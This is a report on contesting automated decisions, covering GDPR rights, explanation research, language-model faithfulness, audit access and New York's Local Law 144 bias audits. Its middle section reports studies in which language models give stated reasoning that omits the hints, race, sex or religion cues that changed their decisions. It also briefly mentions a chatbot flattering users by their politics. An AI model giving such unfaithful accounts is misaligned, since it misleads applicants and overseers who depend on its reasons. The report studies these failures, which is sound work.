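Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR arguably supports what they ask for, at least for decisions under Article 22. Their case is good for two of their demands. People can already obtain their personal data under Article 15 and have errors corrected under Article 16. Article 22(3) lets them express their point of view, which should include submitting new facts, although the lender need not find those facts convincing.

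The case for what-if access is weaker because it depends on reading the right to an explanation broadly enough to cover answers to a person's own questions. The CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet* that companies could tell people how different data would have changed the result. This is close to what-if access, but it lets the company choose which differences to mention.

Their argument for disclosing multiplicity is the weakest. It relies on recital 71 of the GDPR, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and a low risk of errors but is not binding. Germany's Federal Court has since held that the GDPR gives no right to learn how scientifically sound a scoring model is, and a company would surely argue that disagreement between models is a question of scientific soundness.

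Lenders may also object that what-if access would reveal trade secrets and that reading extra evidence takes staff time. The paper argues that the right to contest is nearly worthless without such evidence, and that a lender unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. That is a fair argument for new legislation, but a court would be unlikely to interpret the current law that way.

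### Questioning the model several times

Huang and Grote also want people to be able to query the model with questions they choose themselves. Their main example is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. He could ask whether a better test result would have got him an interview, and then whether some other change would have.

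A company could not easily anticipate every useful question. A model might reject a woman from an ethnic minority who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man from the same minority, but would have been accepted as a white man. The problem appears only when both characteristics are changed together. With five yes/no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

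The hypothetical applicant would need three queries, each changing one entry, to find that only the missed payment decided the outcome by itself. She would also need to see her file, because a query can show how much an entry matters but not whether the lender recorded it correctly.

Queries have to be limited because the answers can let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Seven queries would reveal the invented lender's entire model. Real models would take far more, but customers could pool their answers, so a limit for each person protects the model only partly. Huang and Grote also recommend case workers who know the model and can suggest what to ask. They accept that this costs money but don't say how much would be reasonable.

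There is some evidence from court cases that access of this kind matters. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which proposes a similar right to test a system with changed inputs, examined 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions. Challengers succeeded in 101 (93%) of the 109 resolved cases where they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, but in only one of the 11 resolved cases where they had none.

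The gap almost certainly overstates the value of access, as Stewart acknowledges, because people with strong cases are more likely to sue and to obtain evidence. Stewart also coded borderline cases as partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as no access if their claims remained general. This made people with better arguments more likely to end up in the group with access. One person did all the coding, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still unresolved.

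In a $365,000 settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup, American regulators relied on results for many applicants, which showed that the company's software filtered out older people. An explanation of one applicant's rejection would not have established that pattern.

### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

A complaint often goes to a staff member who can see the model's output. Explanations could help applicants indirectly by helping staff notice when the model is wrong, but there is little experimental evidence that they do.

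In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people relied on AI advice appropriately more often when they were given explanations, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, they overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

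Experts do not seem to gain much from explanations either. A review of medical imaging research, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses for imaginary patients. The AI's suggestions did not influence them more when a simple explanation was added. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness also did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions.

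Other results are more favourable. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites several earlier experiments in which explanations improved accuracy. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), roughly 200 people judged whether claims were true, and reported using the explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. One wrote that the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. So explanations can help some people with some tasks, but a lender can't assume they will help its staff spot a wrongful refusal. Its reviewers would probably do better to check the applicant's file and evidence before they look at the model's reasons.

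### Explanations and the wish to appeal

Researchers know much less about the people affected by decisions. The medical imaging review describes an experiment with 118 non-experts, who understood counterfactuals better than LIME. But understanding an explanation is easier than using it to find a mistake. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases they handled.

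Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, gives the average answers on a seven-point scale:

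| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The release presents this as good news for courts, which have reason to want more trust. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* that people see judging by machines as less fair than judging by humans. According to the release, explanations work largely by making people feel that the court respects them.

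Respect is valuable, but a ruling can be respectful and still be wrong. The description of how the AI works contained nothing about the participant's own case, so it can't have discouraged appeals by showing that the ruling was right. Yet it reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for the other explanation. The release doesn't mention a comparison between correct and mistaken rulings, so we can't tell from its figures whether people gave up justified appeals or hopeless ones. Participants were also stating their intentions about an imaginary case. Even with an explanation, their average intention to appeal was above the middle of the scale, and someone facing a real prison sentence or the loss of a home might be harder to discourage.

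The psychologist Christina Pfeuffer reports an online experiment with 929 participants in which a favourable result was the strongest predictor of whether people thought an AI's decision was fair. Many people who were correctly refused will therefore feel wronged, and an explanation that persuades them not to appeal saves everyone time. Other people don't appeal for reasons unrelated to the merits of their case. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey of social media users in which 245 had not appealed against the removal of their posts, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply.

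A lender can't tell from the number of complaints whether its explanations inform people or merely calm them down, because both can reduce complaints. Suppose it refuses 100 people wrongly and 900 rightly, and half of each group complains. That makes 500 complaints, 50 of them justified. If a soothing explanation reduces the rate to 40% in both groups, the lender receives 400 complaints, 40 of them justified. If an informative explanation raises the rate to 70% among the wrongly refused and lowers it to 30% among the others, the lender receives 340 complaints, 70 of them justified.

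Complaints fall in both cases, and fall further with the better explanation. The lender would have to recheck a random sample of unchallenged refusals to find out which kind of explanation it is sending.

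## Can a language model's stated reasoning count as its reasons?

A language model's stated reasoning is weak evidence of why it made a decision. When asked why they rejected a job applicant, models give fluent answers, but in experiments such answers have often left out something that changed the decision, including the applicant's apparent race or sex. An organisation that needs reliable reasons can use the language model only to collect facts from documents and let a written rule decide.

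### Why language models change the problem

Methods such as Shapley values and counterfactual searches work best on a table with a fixed list of features, which a CV or case file doesn't have. A language model processes the whole text, and anything in it can affect the output, from a college's name to the tone of a sentence. To replace the model with a points score, someone must first decide which facts to take from the text. Unlike older black boxes, a language model can also give an explanation in plain English when asked.

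Hiring is the best-documented use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that the recruitment startups Mercor and Paradox use language models, and that LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, have deployed similar systems. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). The case concerns algorithmic screening broadly, not language models in particular. In public benefits, a model may explain a decision it did not make. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) reports that language models increasingly produce the explanations people receive when a system of fixed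 rules turns them down.

### Faithfulness and how to test it

A language model's stated reasoning, such as the chain of thought it writes step by step before its answer, is faithful if it reflects what determined the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires faithful reasoning to identify every factor that causally affected the output and to describe correctly how those factors worked together. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations from unsound ones. An incomplete explanation omits a factor that influenced the answer, as the invented lender's would if it blamed only the applicant's recent credit applications. An unsound explanation cites a factor that had no influence, such as her postcode, which the lender's model never sees.

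A faithful explanation can still describe a bad decision. "We rejected her because she is a woman" could be perfectly faithful.

Researchers usually can't look up the true cause of an answer, so they create one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the standard test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
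3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it changed their answer. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

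These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, nearly twice its earlier rate, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the marking more generous. When Young marked the same answers a second way, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. A lender therefore can't apply a published rate to its own system. But however Young marked the answers, every model omitted some of the hints that had changed them.

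An applicant would normally see only the final answer, not the longer "thinking" text that comes before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking text and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
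| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the thinking text contained such words in 93.0% of cases, and the answer contained them in none. The word search is crude, since words like "source" and "evaluation" can appear for other reasons, but the gap is too large to ignore. An employer that saves only the model's final explanation may be discarding the better record of how the decision was made.

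### The same application with a different name

Karvonen and Marks tested models on a task closer to real decisions about people than exam questions with planted hints. They gave the models real CVs, changed only the names, and told the models not to discriminate. This instruction worked in a simple version of the task. But when they added details about the employer, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. Changing the name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, and the model's reasoning did not mention race or sex as a factor for any of them.

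Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such influences. Their program suggests factors that might matter, writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor, and compares the decisions. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They counted a factor as unmentioned if the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. The unmentioned factors shifted approval rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

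Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem when it refused, but said the applicant's good credit outweighed the same ratio when it approved. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped.

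This kind of explanation is very hard to challenge. The refused applicant can check her debt ratio and will find it correct, and it is lawful and sensible for a lender to consider it. She could discover the problem only by seeing that the model did not count the same ratio against another applicant.

The 12.4% probably makes the model look somewhat worse than it is. The model answered each version of an application only once, and its answers can vary from run to run, so some decisions may have flipped by chance. A faithful explanation of those decisions would not mention religion. But chance should flip about as many decisions in each direction, so it doesn't explain the 3.7-point gap.

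Some of the influences were unrelated to race, sex or religion. Gemma 3 27B's approval rate for loan applications was 4.8 percentage points higher when the application suggested good English, and 4.4 points higher when its tone was formal. A lender may not know that its model favors formal writing, and an applicant whose explanation cites her debt ratio won't know either.

Mentioning a factor does not make an explanation faithful either. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and similar characteristics far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it dismissed them as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count a denial as a mention, so their list omits any real influence that a model routinely denies. Even when a denial is true, whether a model includes it can depend on who the applicant is. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) had language models explain the decisions of a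 separate predictive model. In one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added, for 38% of non-white applicants but only 12% of white ones, a statement that race and gender had played no role.

Some newer models show smaller gaps. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. No later model significantly favoured White-sounding names, and several favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. The models had to answer with a single word, so the test provides no evidence about their reasons. It also left out the employer descriptions that made the gaps appear in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

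The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries from 2,484 CVs. Estimates for the men's versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average, though part of the gap came from differences in the adjectives the CVs used for men and women. An employer therefore has to test its own model on the task it will perform. Human reviewers may not catch the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with a simulated AI and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time even when it was moderately biased by race.

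### Looking inside the model

If a model's written reasons are unreliable, perhaps researchers can read the real ones from its internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained to read one thing from them, such as whether the model's answer is likely to be correct. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removes evidence from a prompt or plants misleading evidence, then compares the change in the probe's reading with the change in the model's stated forecast. A probe could show that a hiring model's activations contain the applicant's race, but that alone would not show that race affected the decision.

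Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow cause and effect inside a model. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains, they replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute. For a single prompt, they then draw a graph that links the input words, through internal features, to the possible next words. Each arrow has a weight for how much one item contributed to another. This is the closest thing available to a record of how a model reached one output. But the graph describes the substitute, which may differ from the real model, much as a LIME formula differs from a lender's black box. It also covers the choice of only one next word, while a reasoned decision can run to thousands of words. Anthropic, which has published work of this kind, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we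 don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

Researchers can also edit the activations. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's average activations for texts about Black and White people, and treated the difference as a direction that represents race. They found a direction for sex in the same way. While the model read CVs, they moved its activations to the midpoint along both directions. The race and sex gaps in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5. This is good evidence that information about race and sex had caused the gaps. The method doesn't explain why any one applicant was rejected, and it requires the model's weights, which commercial developers often withhold.

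In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In some runs the agent could also use one of three tools for reading activations, but none of them improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature and the behaviour, but rarely included a claim that one caused the other. For one tool, an explicit causal claim appeared in only 0.6% of the cases where the change did alter the behaviour.

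The researchers found the right answers by making each change and running the model again. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in 1 of 30 after they renamed two items in the code.

A court could use the same method. Suppose an expert runs a rejected applicant's CV 30 times under her own name and 30 times under a man's name, and the model rejects it 24 times under her name and 9 times under the man's. A judge can understand this result without understanding activations. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at about $1 to $2. The employer would have to keep the exact prompt and have access to the same version of the model. The main weakness is that someone has to suspect a factor before testing it, so reruns can confirm or rule out a particular influence but can't produce a complete list of reasons.

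### The comparison with human decision-makers

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post on the law firm Debevoise's Data Blog, argues that people can't fully explain their decisions either. A loan officer may not know how far her view of the economy affected a refusal, or exactly why she doubted the applicant's income from a second job. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires only the specific reasons for the refusal, not a full account of her thinking. According to the post, generative AI can already meet a comparable standard for most decisions.

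The argument is right about how little the law demands, but the same post undermines its conclusion by conceding that a language model's answer about why it gave an output "almost certainly won't be accurate". Regulation B requires lenders to state the factors they actually considered, and the CJEU requires them to explain the procedure they actually applied. A lender that relies on the model's account has no good basis for doing either.

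A lender can remove an applicant's name and run a language model on the application again in seconds, but nobody can make a loan officer forget the name and decide the case afresh. The lender also has more reason to check the model, because a hidden preference in one model can affect every application it handles. Whether machines should face a stricter standard than people is a separate question.

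### Leaving the decision to a written rule

A different design takes the reasons from written rules instead of asking the language model for them. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) sketches a system for small claims in which a language model reads the documents and extracts the parties, amounts, dates and descriptions of defects. A separate program then applies written rules, such as time limits and caps on damages. An employer could likewise have a model extract each applicant's months of relevant experience and then apply a fixed minimum. If the employer tells a rejected applicant that she fell below the minimum, that reason is faithful because the rule determined the decision.

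The extraction can still go wrong. *CPUNeSy* (2026) has a model extract the facts twice and gives no answer if the two versions differ. In its example, two people agree to sign a service contract within thirty days, and one then refuses. Both extractions produce the same four facts, and fixed rules of contract law then derive the answer from them. This check catches random errors but not a mistake that the model makes every time. A model might consistently count unpaid work as irrelevant, or record less experience for women. The employer can test for the second mistake by swapping the names on CVs. This is easier than testing a hiring decision, because a person can check the recorded experience by counting the months on the CV.

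Language models are also less reliable than ordinary programs at applying complicated rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), by the makers of a rule engine, reports that language models make systematic errors when a legal rule has exceptions within exceptions. In the makers' system, a language model drafts the rules as code and the engine applies them. The engine made no errors on the test rules, which shows only that it runs the code correctly. Someone with legal training still has to check that the code matches the law.

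Even when a rule produces the correct decision, a language model's explanation of it can be poor. Arunkumar V gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above $100,000 and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned only that the assets were too high. That is true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

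Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, three of them for American benefits and student aid. When more than one rule could block a request, the share of explanations that cited enough facts to make a reversal possible ranged from 23% to 99% across models. The most advanced models scored 92% to 99% overall, but averaged only 84% when there were four or more independent reasons to block a request. Telling the models to name every rule considerably improved the results of most of the weaker ones.

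The better solution was to have the program that applies the rules work out all the reasons, and to use the language model only to put them into words. Three small models given the full list of reasons averaged 95%. An agency that already has its rules in code can do this cheaply, and it no longer has to rely on the model to find the reasons.

This design suits decisions with clear criteria, such as eligibility for benefits or minimum qualifications for a job. If an employer adds a line to its rule for "motivation, rated 1 to 5 by the language model", one of the rule's inputs is again a black box. An applicant who gets a 2 can see that the rating kept her from getting an interview, but the model's stated reasoning is her only explanation for why it wasn't higher.

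## What can an audit establish about a model that stays hidden?

An audit can establish that a hidden model selects one group less often than another, or that it makes a particular mistake, without revealing to the public how the model works. The auditor's access determines what else the audit can establish. New York City requires audits of average results for some hiring software. An applicant can't learn from such an audit why the software rejected her, and if groups are small or data are missing, the audit may not even show whether the software disadvantages anyone.

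### Four kinds of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. "Black-box" here describes what the auditor can see, so the term can apply even to a simple model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can show | What she can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | The output for any input she submits | That the model makes a certain mistake, or treats two similar people differently | That it makes no mistakes on inputs she did not try |
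| Outputs with scores (one form of grey-box) | Also the score or probability behind each output | Small penalties that do not change the decision | How the model arrives at the penalty |
| Full access to the weights (white-box) | The model's entire calculation | How the model responds to any change, and often what information it uses | Whether the training data were sound |
| Data and development records (outside-the-box) | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Whom the data left out, and what the developers knew | How the finished model behaves, unless she can also run it |

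Suppose an auditor sends the invented lender all eight possible applications and gets back only approvals and refusals. Recent credit applications appear to make no difference to people with a clean record, because the lender approves these people either way. If the lender also returns the scores, the auditor sees that recent applications lower the score from 0.94 to 0.90. But she can't tell from any number of queries whether 94 in 100 people with a clean record and no recent applications actually repay. She needs the lender's records for that.

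Eight queries are enough only because this model has eight possible inputs. With twenty yes/no features, 10,000 queries would cover less than 1% of the possible inputs.

### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but no finite number of queries can prove that a fault is absent without further assumptions. The auditor also has to guess which inputs to try. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, and use this to guide the search for failures.

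An auditor with access to the model's internals can also check what information they contain. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users by adapting to their politics. Testers could try hundreds of conversations without catching it. If a classifier could not tell from the chatbot's internal activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both alike. It still wouldn't be proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

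Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any audit of a trained model should at least include queries. Queries test the system itself rather than a description of it. They work on any type of model and carry less risk than deeper access. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more than queries.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a minimum level of access can still be insufficient. Much of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite concerns attacks on image and language models. If a credit score uses a dozen known criteria, a regulator could answer most of her questions with the repayment records and the scores returned by queries. A language model that reads CVs has no practical limit on its possible inputs, so the case for access to its weights is much stronger.

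Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses on the company's own servers without being able to copy the weights, or work at its offices under confidentiality agreements. On-site inspection has a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into facilities. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. That may be true of source code, which reveals little about how a trained model behaves, but it is not an argument against access to weights or training data.

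### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Until 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score (*Inside the Suspicion Machine*, 2023).

Queries alone could have revealed those effects. But the files also showed what the model's 315 inputs were, and that some were caseworkers' opinions, such as how well a person could persuade others. An auditor who could only submit test cases might have measured how much such an input mattered without learning that it was a caseworker's opinion.

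Outsiders can investigate only systems they know about. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list, from March, documented a record number of tools.

### A bias audit with numbers

Hiring audits usually measure the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose an employer's software selects 200 of 400 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another. The rates are 50% and 42%, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84.

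American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group generally counts as evidence that the selection method disadvantages the first group. The rule is not the legal definition of discrimination, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

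The invented employer passes at 0.84, but with only 100 applicants in the smaller group, luck could easily account for the result. If p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√[ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) ] = √[ 0.50/200 + 0.58/42 ] ≈ 0.128.

To get a 95% interval, the auditor divides and multiplies 0.84 by e^(1.96 × 0.128), which is about 1.285. The interval runs from 0.65 to 1.08, so the software could be selecting the smaller group at anywhere from about two-thirds of the other group's rate to slightly above it. If it had selected three fewer people from the smaller group, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the employer would have failed. Even with ten times as many applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.78 to 0.91 and still include 0.8.

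### From the average to one applicant

The software did not select 58 people from the smaller group. If it had selected this group at the higher rate of 50%, eight more of them would have been selected. The audit doesn't identify those eight, so none of the 58 can use it to show that she should have been selected.

A perfect impact ratio would not help them either, because the ratio takes no account of whether applicants were qualified or whether the software read their CVs correctly. Software that scored every applicant at random would select all groups at about the same rate and have a ratio near 1.00, although it had no good reason for any of its decisions.

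Averages are still useful to a regulator, because a modest gap between two groups shows up only across many decisions. To learn about the decision on one applicant, someone has to test that applicant's file, for example by running it again under a different name.

### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 is the main field test of compulsory bias audits. The city council passed it in November 2021, and the city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. The text and the city's rules are in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021). An employer may not use certain software to screen applicants for jobs or employees for promotion unless

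- an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year,
- the employer has published a summary of the results on its website, and
- candidates who live in the city have had ten business days' notice that it will use the software and which qualifications or characteristics the software will assess.

The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require ratios for age or disability. She can do these calculations from a table of past results, without querying the model. The law therefore guarantees her less access than any level listed in the table above.

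The law does not require employers to act on an audit's results, however bad they are. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the agency that enforces the law, confirms that employers can keep using software with poor ratios, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

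Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, with each day of unlawful use counting separately.

The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and two interviews 30% each, the law covers the software. The same software, still weighted at 40%, is not covered if a single interview also counts for 40% and a written test for 20%.

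The city's own examples show how imprecise the ratios can be. In one, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of the women would raise it to 0.90. The 95% interval for the original ratio, calculated by the method used above, runs from about 0.44 to 1.40. The rules do not require employers to publish an interval, and the agency has set no standard of statistical significance.

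An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless numbers, but the smallest groups may then get no audit at all. More data would help, and the rules let auditors combine records from several employers, but a combined figure is less informative about any one of them.

Some software scores applicants and leaves the employer to choose a cut-off. For such software, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose two groups have 500 applicants each, and 250 in each group score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is then 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are from one group and 20 from the other, the interview rates are 16% and 4%, a ratio of 0.25. The required audit would not show this difference.

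### The search for 391 employers' audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a determined job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

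The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might have posted the report where the students did not look. It could also have sent its notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

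Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that many of the hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the Cornell search began, though it may have stopped using the software.

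Withholding a bad audit can save a company money. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants or federal regulators win much more. The missing audits are therefore probably worse on average than the published ones, though nobody outside the companies can check.

### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, although none of those low ratios compared men with women overall. An audit can contain more than twenty ratios, some for tiny groups, so one may fall below 0.8 by chance, which makes the 53% less alarming.

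Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several it lacked this information for most applicants. The city does not let auditors guess an applicant's race or sex when it is missing.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants did not state their group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

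s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

Suppose 50 more people applied to the invented employer without stating their group. The smaller group's selection rate could then be anything from 42/150 = 28% to 92/150 = 61%. Both figures assume that all 50 belong to this group. The lower one assumes that the software rejected them all, and the upper one that it selected them all. If the other group's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.56 to 1.23.

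By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, because the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When they divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. That is a fairer estimate of how many results are in doubt, but it doesn't measure how many tools are biased.

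Some audits contained no real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function. With enough simulated applicants, random scores will produce roughly equal rates across groups, however the software treats real applicants.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

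A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

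The city relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called its hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The piece appeared on the blog of DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

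All 32 companies had already published an audit, so we can learn little from the review about the harder cases, employers that published nothing. The city said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, though it had done little to look for them. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to handle complaints better and check published audits more closely. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

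The city showed signs of a tougher approach in 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that it is developing a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency under Commissioner Sam Levine, who has more money and staff than before. If the agency puts some of this effort into enforcing Local Law 144, its investigators could ask employers directly what software they use, which the Cornell students could not do.

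### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for getting the audit, though the software's vendor can also arrange it. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. An ordinary audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

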